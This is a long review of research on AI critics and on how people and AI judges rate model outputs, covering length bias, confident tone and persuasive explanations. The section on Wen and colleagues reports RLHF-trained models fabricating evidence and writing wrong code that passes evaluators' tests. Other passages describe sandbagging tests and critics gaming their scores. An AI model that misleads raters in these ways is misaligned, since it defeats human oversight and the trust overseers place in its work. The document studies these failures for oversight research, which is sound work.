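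These figures don't show that the critiques made raters four times as good at finding errors, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% appears to cover "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT flagged the worse answers, people working alone might also have downgraded more than 6% of them. Some of the difference could therefore come from CriticGPT picking out suspicious answers, which is useful but different from helping people judge them. Some contractors may also have accepted false criticisms, and there was no answer key to show how many. A fairer test would have given the flagged answers to a second group without the critiques and included some answers known to be correct.

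The same data does provide some evidence for preference scores. When McAleese and colleagues prioritized answers whose critiques the reward model scored highly, contractors found problems more often and saw fewer false alarms. A score trained on overall ratings could therefore tell useful critiques from bad ones, at least in the contractors' judgment.

OpenAI ultimately wanted better ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and so a better ChatGPT. The study did not test this, because doing so would have meant training separate models with and without the critic's help. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but they warned that critics could also introduce consistent new biases into the ratings. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was beginning to build critics like CriticGPT into its rating process, and it later trained a separate reviewer for code.

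### Rewarding correct verdicts

Some more recent methods don't use human ratings of critiques. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to solve maths problems and criticise its own work as it went. After each step, the model writes a short comment and marks the step correct or incorrect. Because the problems have known answers, the training program can check whether the model's verdict on its final answer is right.

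Xu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate about 5,000 solutions with comments written by GPT-5, leaving out examples in which GPT-5 misjudged the final answer. After this stage the model was far too lenient, accepting 98.8% of its correct answers but catching only 11.4% of the wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning, giving it one reward for solving the problem and another for correctly judging whether its own answer was right. For comparison, they also trained a version without the second reward.

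| | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11.4% | 98.8% |
| Reinforcement learning without the critique reward | 21.2% | 95.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with the critique reward | 42.6% | 89.8% |

The critique reward doubled the catch rate, but it also produced more false alarms. About 29% of the final model's answers in this test were wrong. At that error rate, in 1,000 answers, the reward would raise the number of wrong answers caught from about 61 to 124 and the number of correct answers rejected from about 31 to 72. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens to a rejected answer. If the model can try again, a false alarm does little harm, but a person who has to check each one may prefer the more lenient critic.

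Xu and colleagues found a similar trade-off for individual steps. The critique reward raised the share of wrong steps caught from 31.6% to 57.3%, but lowered the share of correct steps accepted from 93.9% to 85.1%. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to identify the wrong steps because nobody had labelled them by hand. Its verdicts on final answers matched the answer key about 90% of the time.

The larger problem is that the reward depends only on the verdict, so a critique that rejects a wrong answer for a bad reason gets the same reward as one that finds the actual mistake. This matters less if the model uses the critique only to decide whether to try again, but a person reviewing the work needs the right reason. The critic also misses obvious mistakes. In one solution, it accepted a step that converted 3 megaparsecs, a unit of distance in astronomy, into 3,000 parsecs instead of 3 million.

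The experiment covered only maths, with one small model and one training run. Xu and colleagues also did not train a comparable critic on human ratings. Their results show that a model can learn to catch more errors when trained on known answers, but not whether it would have learned less from human preferences.

### Rewarding the right reasons

In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reward good explanations as well as correct verdicts. They worked on reward models that compare two answers, write a critique and choose the better answer. Developers usually reward such a model when it chooses the answer that people preferred. But with only two options, it can often choose correctly for a bad reason, and the training then reinforces the bad critique.

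They used 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 came with a critique written by a person. A second model learned from these critiques to list the points that a good critique of a given comparison should make. It could then produce similar lists for the other 48,000. For each point, a checker decides whether the new critique covers it correctly, leaves it out or gets it wrong. If m is the number of points it covers correctly, u the number it leaves out and e the number it gets wrong, the critique's score is

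$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

Suppose there are five points, and the critique covers three, leaves out one and gets one wrong. Its score is 6/9, or 0.67. If it had left out the last point instead of getting it wrong, its score would have been 6/8, or 0.75, so a wrong statement lowers the score more than an omission does. The model receives this score as a bonus only if it also chooses the answer that people preferred.

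The bonus brought the model's critiques closer to human ones. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to compare the two in cases where the model had chosen the preferred answer. Without the bonus, 25.8% of the model's critiques overlapped too little with the human critic's main arguments. With the full method, this fell to 17.1%. In a separate test with a smaller model, critiques from the full method agreed better with human critiques than those from other training methods did. They were about the same length, so length alone does not explain the improvement.

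The reward models also chose the preferred answer more often with the full method. The larger of Li and colleagues' two models averaged 70.3% across seven benchmarks with the full method and 67.4% when rewarded only for its choice. Two earlier methods that reward similarity to human critiques, RC-GRPO and RM-NLHF, scored 66.6% and 67.2%.

A more useful test is whether these critics can train better models. Li and colleagues used each reward model to train a small chatbot, then tested the chatbot on IFEval, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. IFEval uses programs to check whether a response follows precise instructions, such as a word limit. The other two rely on an AI judge's opinion.

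| Critic used to train the chatbot | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Rewarded for its choice alone | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Trained with EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

The critic that learned only from choices raised the chatbot's scores from the AI judges, but the chatbot scored about one point lower on the instructions that a program could check. This could mean that training improved how good the responses seemed more than how well they met the requirements, but a drop this small could also be chance. With EnGRICH, all three scores rose.

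EnGRICH still depends heavily on human opinion. The correct choice is whichever answer people preferred, and the list of points comes from what human critics tend to mention. A critic that finds an error everyone else missed earns no bonus unless the error is on the list. The formula also has no penalty for false claims about anything not on the list, so a critique could cover all five points, add ten imaginary problems and still get a perfect score. Li and colleagues found no large increase in length, which suggests that their models did not exploit this, but a developer who trained for longer would need to check.

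### Training assistants to predict experiments

Transluce has proposed using ground truth on a much larger scale to train assistants that study AI models. It would write many experiments as Python programs, run them on a model and train the assistant to predict the results. Nobody has to rate the results, because they come directly from running the programs.

To test when a model sandbags, a program can generate a set of tasks and give each one to the model twice, once with a label saying it is a safety evaluation and once without. An AI judge then scores the skill of every response from 0 to 10. If the average score is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, the program reports that the model sandbagged on that kind of task.

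The assistant trains on the records of such experiments. It is given the program and the result "sandbagged", and has to predict which kind of task produced that result. After enough examples, it should be able to suggest kinds of task on which the model is likely to sandbag, and a person can run the program to check. Transluce wants about 100,000 different programs with 10,000 sets of inputs each, or a billion records. Many of the programs would come from experiments described in published research. In a later stage, the assistant would make several attempts at harder questions and receive rewards based on the programs' results.

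*Foundation Models for Oversight* describes a plan and has no results from a trained assistant, but a smaller project has applied the same principle. In *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, Steinhardt describes an assistant that explains what activates a particular neuron in a language model. The researchers score each explanation by having a second model use it to predict when the neuron will be active, then comparing the predictions with the neuron's real behaviour. An assistant trained this way from a small model, Llama-8B, outperformed GPT-4.

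The assistant could still game that score by writing explanations that suited the predicting model and not human readers. A team member acknowledged in the comments on the essay that this was probably happening to some extent. But when the team compared explanations by hand, the ones with higher scores did seem better.

Transluce argues that its training data can never be wrong because it records what the programs actually produced. Those results are accurate, but the conclusions drawn from them can be wrong. In the sandbagging example, an AI judge marks the responses, and it might give lower marks to cautious answers that are just as skilful. The program would then report sandbagging where there was none, and the assistant would learn to predict the judge's mistake. The 1.5-point threshold is also a human choice. The results can show that the gap is larger than that, but someone has to decide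 whether such a gap amounts to sandbagging.

Transluce leaves that decision to the last stage of training, when the assistant would train on human ratings. People would write their own questions and rate how well the assistant turned each one into a program, explained it and answered it. To preserve what the assistant learned in earlier stages, Transluce would mix in some of the data from those stages and discourage the assistant from changing too much. A different group of people would then judge whether the programs and explanations were accurate.

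## Experiments on the length of a review

CriticGPT's critiques were longer than human ones and also caught more bugs, so raters could have preferred them for either reason. To separate the two, researchers need reviews that differ only in length. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) made such reviews for a randomized trial at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. They took ten reviews that human experts had written about ten submitted papers and lengthened each one without adding useful content. Then 458 researchers each scored either the original or the longer version of one review, assigned at random.

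Goldberg and colleagues used crude padding to lengthen the reviews. They opened sections by restating the heading as a sentence, repeated the summary under strengths and weaknesses, wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers in words, and copied in the abstract of the paper under review. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755. The evaluators worked in the paper's area and had access to the paper, but they had not reviewed it and did not know that the experiment was about length.

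On a seven-point scale, the original reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29. To measure the effect, Goldberg and colleagues paired every score for a padded review with every score for the original version of the same review. They then calculated

$$\tau = P(\text{long} > \text{short}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie})$$

The padded version had a 0.64 chance of getting the higher score, with ties split evenly (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.69). A value of 0.5 would mean no bias.

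On the Elo scale, 0.64 corresponds to a lead of about 100 points, slightly more than the 92 points by which CriticGPT led human critics on naturally occurring bugs. Padding alone can therefore produce a lead of that size. The comparison is rough, because CriticGPT's raters saw the critiques side by side, and anyone who saw a review beside its padded version would probably notice the repetition. But critiques from two different tools rarely share their wording, so padding in one would be harder to spot.

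The effect is also large compared with the real differences in quality between reviews. Goldberg and colleagues fitted a statistical model to a much bigger set of scores from the same conference and estimated that the underlying quality of reviews has a standard deviation of about 0.76 points. Padding added 0.56 points, enough to lift an average review above roughly three quarters of the others.

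| | Effect (0.5 = no bias) | Difference in mean score |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall score (seven-point scale)** | | |
| All 458 evaluators | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 334 reviewers | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 124 meta-reviewers | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| **Separate criteria (five-point scale)** | | |
| Coverage | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Constructiveness | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Substantiation | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Understanding | 0.57 | 0.25 |

Meta-reviewers oversee the other reviewers at a conference, so they have more practice judging reviews. Their bias looks a little smaller, but its confidence interval runs from 0.52 to 0.71, which is too wide to show that practice helps.

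Padding affected scores for coverage most, meaning whether a review addresses everything it should. Omissions are harder to check than claims, so many evaluators probably judged coverage by the review's length. This is a problem for preference scores because coverage is the criterion closest to a catch rate.

The trial used only ten reviews, all written by people, and the evaluators were volunteers whose scores had no consequences. Nobody had a list of the errors in the papers. So although the trial shows that padding raises a review's score, it cannot tell us how often raters would choose a long review over a shorter one that found more errors.

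### Disagreement and favourable reviews

The rest of the study used unaltered reviews, with 7,740 evaluators and 24,638 evaluations. When two people scored the same two reviews and neither scored them equally, they ranked them in opposite orders 28% to 32% of the time, depending on the criterion, compared with 50% for random scores. In the fitted model, a review's quality explains only about a third of the variation in its scores. Some of the rest comes from evaluators who are generally harsh or lenient, but most comes from individual reactions to particular reviews. A developer can average out this noise by hiring more raters, but that doesn't remove length bias, because it pushes the average in one direction.

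Authors also favoured positive reviews of their own papers. Goldberg and colleagues found 418 cases in which an author had scored both a review recommending acceptance and one recommending rejection of the same paper. They kept only pairs of similar length that other evaluators had rated within a point of each other. The authors scored the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average, and the effect measure was 0.82, compared with 0.64 for padding. In surveys like the one Jayaram and colleagues ran, where authors rate AI feedback on their own papers, a tool may therefore score lower for finding a serious flaw.

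### Length and noticing mistakes

Length might also change how well people judge what they read. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to evaluate 15 AI-written answers to critical-thinking questions. One question was whether a statement about the importance of free speech in modern society assumes that free speech was not always important in democracies. Each answer gave a step-by-step analysis and then a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had put an error into the conclusion but left the analysis unchanged.

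The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and Friedman and colleagues divided them into thirds by length. They then estimated how often people correctly judged the answers in each third.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer wrong | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| AI answer right | 72% | 81% | 80% |

People did worst with the short wrong answers, so these results do not support a rule that longer is worse. A short analysis may give readers too little to compare with the conclusion, while a long one may tire them or hide the contradiction. Friedman and colleagues could not test these explanations because they did not measure how long people spent reading.

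Even the advantage of medium length is uncertain. There were fewer than three wrong answers per length group on average, and nobody assigned the lengths at random, so one unusually deceptive question could have produced much of the pattern. The confidence intervals are also wide, at 13% to 42% for short wrong answers and 36% to 71% for medium ones. People did about as well as chance (50%) on the medium answers and worse on the others. The "long" answers were only about half the length of the original reviews in the NeurIPS trial, so the experiment provides little evidence about reviews of several hundred words.

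A firmer result is that, at every length, people were much more accurate when the AI was right than when it was wrong. Shortening a tool's comments would probably not stop people from accepting wrong ones.

### Length bias in AI judges

Developers often replace human raters with AI judges to save money, but some AI judges also have a length bias. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI judges on spoken answers from voice assistants. People chose the longer of two answers 56.5% of the time and the shorter 43.5%, a gap of about 13 percentage points. The gap was 14 points for GPT-4o Realtime and 17 for Qwen-Omni-Turbo, but only 4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Du and colleagues conclude that AI judges have the stronger bias, but only two of the three had a larger gap than people did, and the confidence intervals for those two overlap with the human one. Some of the longer answers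 may also have been better, so the gaps may not be due to bias alone.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) removed that uncertainty by showing AI judges pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. The ratio happens to be the same as in the NeurIPS trial. Soumik's measure is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one. On this measure, the human result of 0.64 becomes 2 × 0.64 − 1, or 0.28.

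| Who judged | Preference for the padded version |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Human evaluators (NeurIPS trial) | +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |

The human and AI figures come from different tasks, and the AI judges saw both versions at once, so small differences in the table mean little. But the AI judges clearly differ from one another. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers, while two of the others favoured padding more strongly than people did. All five models could still recognise a complete answer, choosing it at least 88% of the time over a version that Soumik had cut off partway.

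*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 AI judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot comparisons. It used a different measure and a single set of instructions for the judges, and it warns that the result may not hold for other tasks.

Newer models still rank longer medical answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions that physicians had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjusting for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared in the list. In simulated consultations, the difference was between 1.66 and 3 places.

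Ansari and colleagues did not vary length at random, and they had not finished checking the rankings against physicians' opinions, so the longer answers may have partly deserved their higher rankings. They also cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) whose results are harder to explain by the quality of the answers. Some AI judges gave long medical answers high scores even when the researchers had paired the answers with unrelated questions.

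Physicians seem to respond to length as well. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used the same 620 questions and asked 149 practising physicians to compare answers from four AI systems. GPT-5.5 had the worst ratings for accuracy, and its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons. All four systems, including GPT-5.5, had more wins than losses on accuracy and completeness when their answer was the longer one. Length mattered least in judgments of source quality, perhaps because extra text does little to make a source look better.

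*MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on critiques. It tests how well models criticise answers to questions that involve images. The critic says whether an answer is correct and writes an explanation. The researchers check the verdict against a key, and GPT-4.1 scores the explanation out of 10. To keep the scores consistent, GPT-4.1 also sees a reference critique with a fixed score of 8. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 8.2 for its critiques and one with 72 billion scored 6.9, although they were right about the answers almost equally often (82.9% and 83.4% of the time).

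Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller model's longer critiques, and found that critique scores rose with length across the models they tested. This is only a correlation, and a critic can reach the right verdict without explaining it well, so the smaller model's explanations may have been better. But a developer who looked only at the critique scores would have seen a large gap between two models that recognise wrong answers about equally well.

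### Ways to correct for length

Suppose raters prefer Tool B to Tool A in 70% of comparisons, a lead of 147 Elo points, and that Tool B's critiques are twice as long. A regression can divide the lead into a part that goes with length and a part that does not:

$$\text{lead} = Q + b \cdot \log_2\left(\frac{\text{length of B}}{\text{length of A}}\right)$$

Here b is the number of points a tool gains from each doubling of length, and Q is the lead that would remain if the critiques were equally long. In the NeurIPS trial, padding multiplied length by 2.8 and added 100 points, so b is roughly 67. Subtracting 67 from Tool B's lead of 147 leaves a Q of 80, about half the original lead, so raters would prefer Tool B about 61% of the time at equal length.

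*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes the best-known correction of this kind, the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024 for comparing chatbots. They fit a regression to a judge's choices, remove the length term and recalculate how often each chatbot wins. The correction made it harder for a chatbot to raise its score by being wordy, and it brought the scores closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes.

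A developer can also avoid estimating b by comparing only critiques of similar length. Goldberg and colleagues did this when they studied authors' bias, using only pairs in which the longer review was at most 1.5 times the length of the shorter. That limit is fairly loose, because at 67 points per doubling, a critique 1.5 times as long would still win about 56% of comparisons on length alone. A stricter limit leaves fewer pairs, and none if Tool B always writes twice as much as Tool A. Any remaining pairs may come mostly from simple programs on which Tool B wrote little.

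Another method is to give every tool the same number of claims, for example by asking for its three most important findings. A tool then can't add claims by padding its review, though three long claims may still impress a rater. Applying this method to existing reviews requires dividing them into separate claims. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, had GPT-5.2 rewrite conference reviews as lists of self-contained points, grouping sentences about the same issue. In a check of 30 reviews, human raters found no invented or missing content. A fixed limit tests whether a tool can pick out its best findings, but a fourth real bug earns no credit, and a tool can get around the limit by putting two faults in one claim.

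The last method is to score each claim and take the average. *WarrantScore* (Mori, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) does this for the arguments in scientific reviews. It finds each claim and its evidence, then has a language model write out the warrant, which is the unstated assumption that connects them. For example, if a reviewer wants to reject a paper because many studies have already covered its topic, the warrant is that conferences should not accept papers on well-studied topics. A second model rates how plausible the warrant is, and claims without evidence get zero. The average over all claims is the warrant rate, and the final WarrantScore multiplies this rate by the number of words in the review.

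Mori and colleagues tested both versions on 1,000 reviews, which they lengthened by adding an AI-written summary of each review to its end. This raised the average length from 337 to 572 words.

| | Original | Lengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant rate (average per claim) | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| WarrantScore (rate × words) | 105 | 175 |

The average per claim hardly changed, but the full score rose by 66%, almost as much as the word count did. A developer who wants to guard against padding should therefore use the warrant rate alone.

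The multiplication by length comes from SubstanScore, an earlier measure by Guo and colleagues (2023) that Mori and colleagues extended. It brings the scores closer to human ratings. On one set of 50 reviews, the warrant rate had a correlation of 0.69 with people's ratings of how well the reviewer had supported the claims, and the full WarrantScore had a correlation of 0.82. But word count alone predicted the ratings better than the warrant rate did, with a correlation of 0.77. The longer reviews may have had better support, or the raters may have had the same bias as the NeurIPS evaluators. Agreement with human ratings cannot show which is true, so a developer who chooses a scoring method by that standard may choose one that reproduces the raters' bias.

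### When a longer review has more to say

These corrections for length could penalise the better tool, because a reviewer who finds more faults needs more words to describe them. Adding claims does raise the chance of catching a bug, at least up to a point. Kuznetsov and colleagues found a high correlation between the length of a conference review and the number of separate points in it. The review that scored highest on their combined measure of quality was ten pages long, and the reviewed paper's authors offered the reviewer co-authorship. Goldberg and colleagues cite a study by Maddi and Miotti in which articles with longer reviews later received more citations.

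Regression can overcorrect for length. The value of 67 points per doubling came from padding, so it measures only how much raters reward useless text. Developers rarely have such a figure and usually estimate b from ordinary comparisons between tools, where longer critiques also tend to contain more real findings. If they get 160 points per doubling, subtracting that from Tool B's lead of 147 leaves −13, and Tool A now wins 52% of the time. This correction removes the credit for Tool B's additional findings along with the length bias.

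The other methods can have the same problem. If Tool B finds six real bugs and Tool A finds three, and half of each tool's claims are correct, both get the same average score per claim. A limit of three claims per tool would hide most of Tool B's advantage, and comparing only critiques of equal length would leave out many of the programs in which Tool B found more bugs.

Scoring a tool by the known errors it catches avoids most of this difficulty, because padding doesn't catch bugs. A tool can still raise its catch rate by making more claims, and longer critiques take more time to read and check. The developer can count that time against a critique, as Trębacz and colleagues do in their formula for the value of a comment, instead of trying to correct a preference score for length.

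Without known errors to test against, a developer can estimate b by repeating the NeurIPS trial with the tool's own critiques, padding some of them and comparing the scores that different raters give to each version. This takes a fair number of raters. With 458 evaluators, the NeurIPS trial had a confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.69. With only fifty, the interval would be about three times as wide, which would barely be enough to show that the raters were biased.

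## Experiments on convincing arguments for wrong answers

Besides padding a review to make it look better, a model can learn to make a wrong claim sound right, which is harder for a rater to notice. Most experiments on this use answers to questions instead of critiques. But a critique is also an argument, usually that a piece of work is faulty, and its reader has the same problem of telling a sound argument from one that is only convincing.

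### Training a model on approval

Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether RLHF teaches models to convince people that wrong answers are right. They distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward measures whether an answer is correct, the human reward measures whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the training reward is an automatic score that stands in for that person's judgment.

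The experiment used small models, with 7 billion parameters, on a reading task and a programming task. In the reading task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for that choice. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem (34 on average).

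For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar questions and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot, people mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded a program during training if it passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. This crude score had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for true correctness, and was almost as high as the evaluators' correlation with each other (0.63).

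Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers about passages. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer or program came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Reading (task-specific reward) | Reading (general reward) | Programming |
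|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. They spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain their errors.

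### What the models learned to do

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the inventions were more believable afterward. On a question about the effects of open-access publishing, the trained model argued for the wrong answer by quoting economic studies with exact figures, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The model also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments were more consistent after RLHF and their logical errors subtler, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which revealed that its argument was unsound.

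The programming model learned to write wrong programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, although it had no access to those tests. Its programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, and they contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators look for first. On one problem, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the one written after passed 26.8%. Evaluators could easily find the error in the better program because it was clearly organised. They couldn't follow the worse one, so they relied on their own tests, all of which it passed.

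Wen and colleagues also trained models on the oracle reward, and people evaluated them on 160 of the same 250 questions. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than with the training reward, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, training did not reward good explanations, so the arguments were generally unconvincing and evaluators often answered "unsure". A review tool trained only on known errors could likewise find a bug but fail to persuade anyone that it is real.

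### Missing text in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that bugs in the training code may explain much of this result. Their longer account, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reports that the code cut off each story after 482 tokens. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and in almost 90% of cases it judged that too little information remained to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story at all, so they could not identify correct answers. Since the model being trained also usually lacked the information to answer correctly, training could reward little except sounding plausible.

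Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, giving the full story to both models. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but unlike in the original setup, it did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text was not the only factor.

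Their criticism is also limited, because they did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the model, either with the task-specific reward or on programming. The programming code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they would be surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming result.

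Wen and colleagues reply that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, to imitate people who have no time to read a long source. They add that shortening inputs is common when computing power is limited, and that they never instructed or explicitly rewarded the models to deceive. It is reasonable to study how people judge answers without reading the source, but the original paper presented the setup as a standard RLHF pipeline and did not mention the missing text.

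The human results still show that people can approve most of a model's wrong answers even with the source in front of them. These results are weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model. The experiment is most relevant when the score cannot reflect correctness, for example when a rater compares two critiques of code that uses an unfamiliar library.

Later experiments did not repeat this one, but they found related effects of RLHF. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a test called Marketplace, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). On political questions the increases were smaller, about 4% to 10%.

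*RLHS* (2025) attributes part of the problem to timing. People usually rate an answer before they know how following it would turn out, so a model can get higher ratings by raising their expectations. The paper proposes collecting ratings after simulating the consequences. A developer of review tools could similarly ask programmers to rate a comment only after they have confirmed or ruled out the bug it reports.

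### Explanations that make people agree

An explanation can make people more willing to accept an answer without helping them tell whether it is right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem. Each saw eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every answer they judged correctly.

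The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's raw reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an explanation of why the answer was correct, and arguments both for and against it.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% | – |
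| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

One-sided arguments raised overall acceptance from 57.3% to 66.0%. Arguments for and against left acceptance at 57.3% but raised accuracy from 53.8% to 60.4%, because people accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

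Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, and that they increase false trust. Their results do not fit this conclusion well. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and it was highest in the group that saw no explanation. They suggest that these participants knew too little to judge an answer on its own. If so, the explanations gave the other groups some useful information. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 percentage points and of wrong answers by 3.8. Raw reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones.

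All of these differences are uncertain. Each group made about 200 judgments, so the gap in accuracy between two groups has a standard error of about 5 points, and the 6.6-point advantage of arguments for and against could be chance. Length may also have helped that format, since the model could write up to 250 words for each side, compared with 250 in total for the one-sided argument.

The helpfulness ratings are more relevant to preference scoring. People called the one-sided argument helpful most often (83.0%) and the raw reasoning least often (56.5%), although they were slightly more accurate with the raw reasoning than with the one-sided argument. A developer who chose by helpfulness would pick the one-sided argument, which also led people to accept wrong answers most often. The ratings don't quite measure usefulness, because people were asked whether the explanation helped them understand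 how the AI reached its answer.

Finding an explanation helpful also went with lower accuracy for raw reasoning but higher accuracy for arguments. When people found the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and were right 55.8% of the time. When they did not, they accepted only 35.6% and were right 66.7% of the time. With arguments for and against, people were right 64.0% of the time when they found the arguments helpful and 50.9% when they did not. One-sided arguments showed a smaller difference in the same direction, 59.6% compared with 50.0%.

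### Confident tone

A reviewer can write "this function crashes on an empty list" or "this function might have trouble with an empty list". The first is easier to check and act on, but it also sounds more authoritative, even if it is false. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied this effect by varying the assertiveness of model outputs. People preferred the more assertive outputs. Assertiveness also distorted how they marked errors, so asking raters to mark mistakes separately does not fully remove the bias.

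Hosking and colleagues found that overall preference scores reflected many types of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. They also found preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. Wen and colleagues later saw a similar change in evaluators, who more often said they were 100% confident in a wrong answer on the reading task after the model had undergone RLHF.

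Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, who found that people who read language models' default explanations overestimate the models' accuracy. Asking models to state their confidence may not solve this, because Xiong and colleagues found that models often overstate it, especially on specialised subjects.

Accurate confidence scores may not be enough either. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, with an older kind of AI system, showing people the scores brought their trust closer to the system's real accuracy but did not improve their decisions. With a score of 70%, people can expect three errors in ten answers but can't tell which three. Kim and colleagues (2025) had more success with information people could use to judge the particular case. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but sources and visible inconsistencies made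 them rely less on the wrong ones. For a review tool, specific comments may therefore help more than a confidence label.

### Wrong advice with and without feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well newer models can argue for wrong answers when told to. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In one experiment, the adviser, GPT-4.5, was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all four. The fifth was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

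Some participants learned the correct answer after each question and others did not. For some participants, Jones and colleagues also replaced the conversation with a bare hint, a single message that stated an answer without reasons. The table shows how often participants switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

| Adviser's record and feedback | Conversation | Bare hint |
|---|---|---|
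| Always right, with feedback | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong, with feedback | 21% | 6% |
| Always right, no feedback | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong, no feedback | 48% | 16% |

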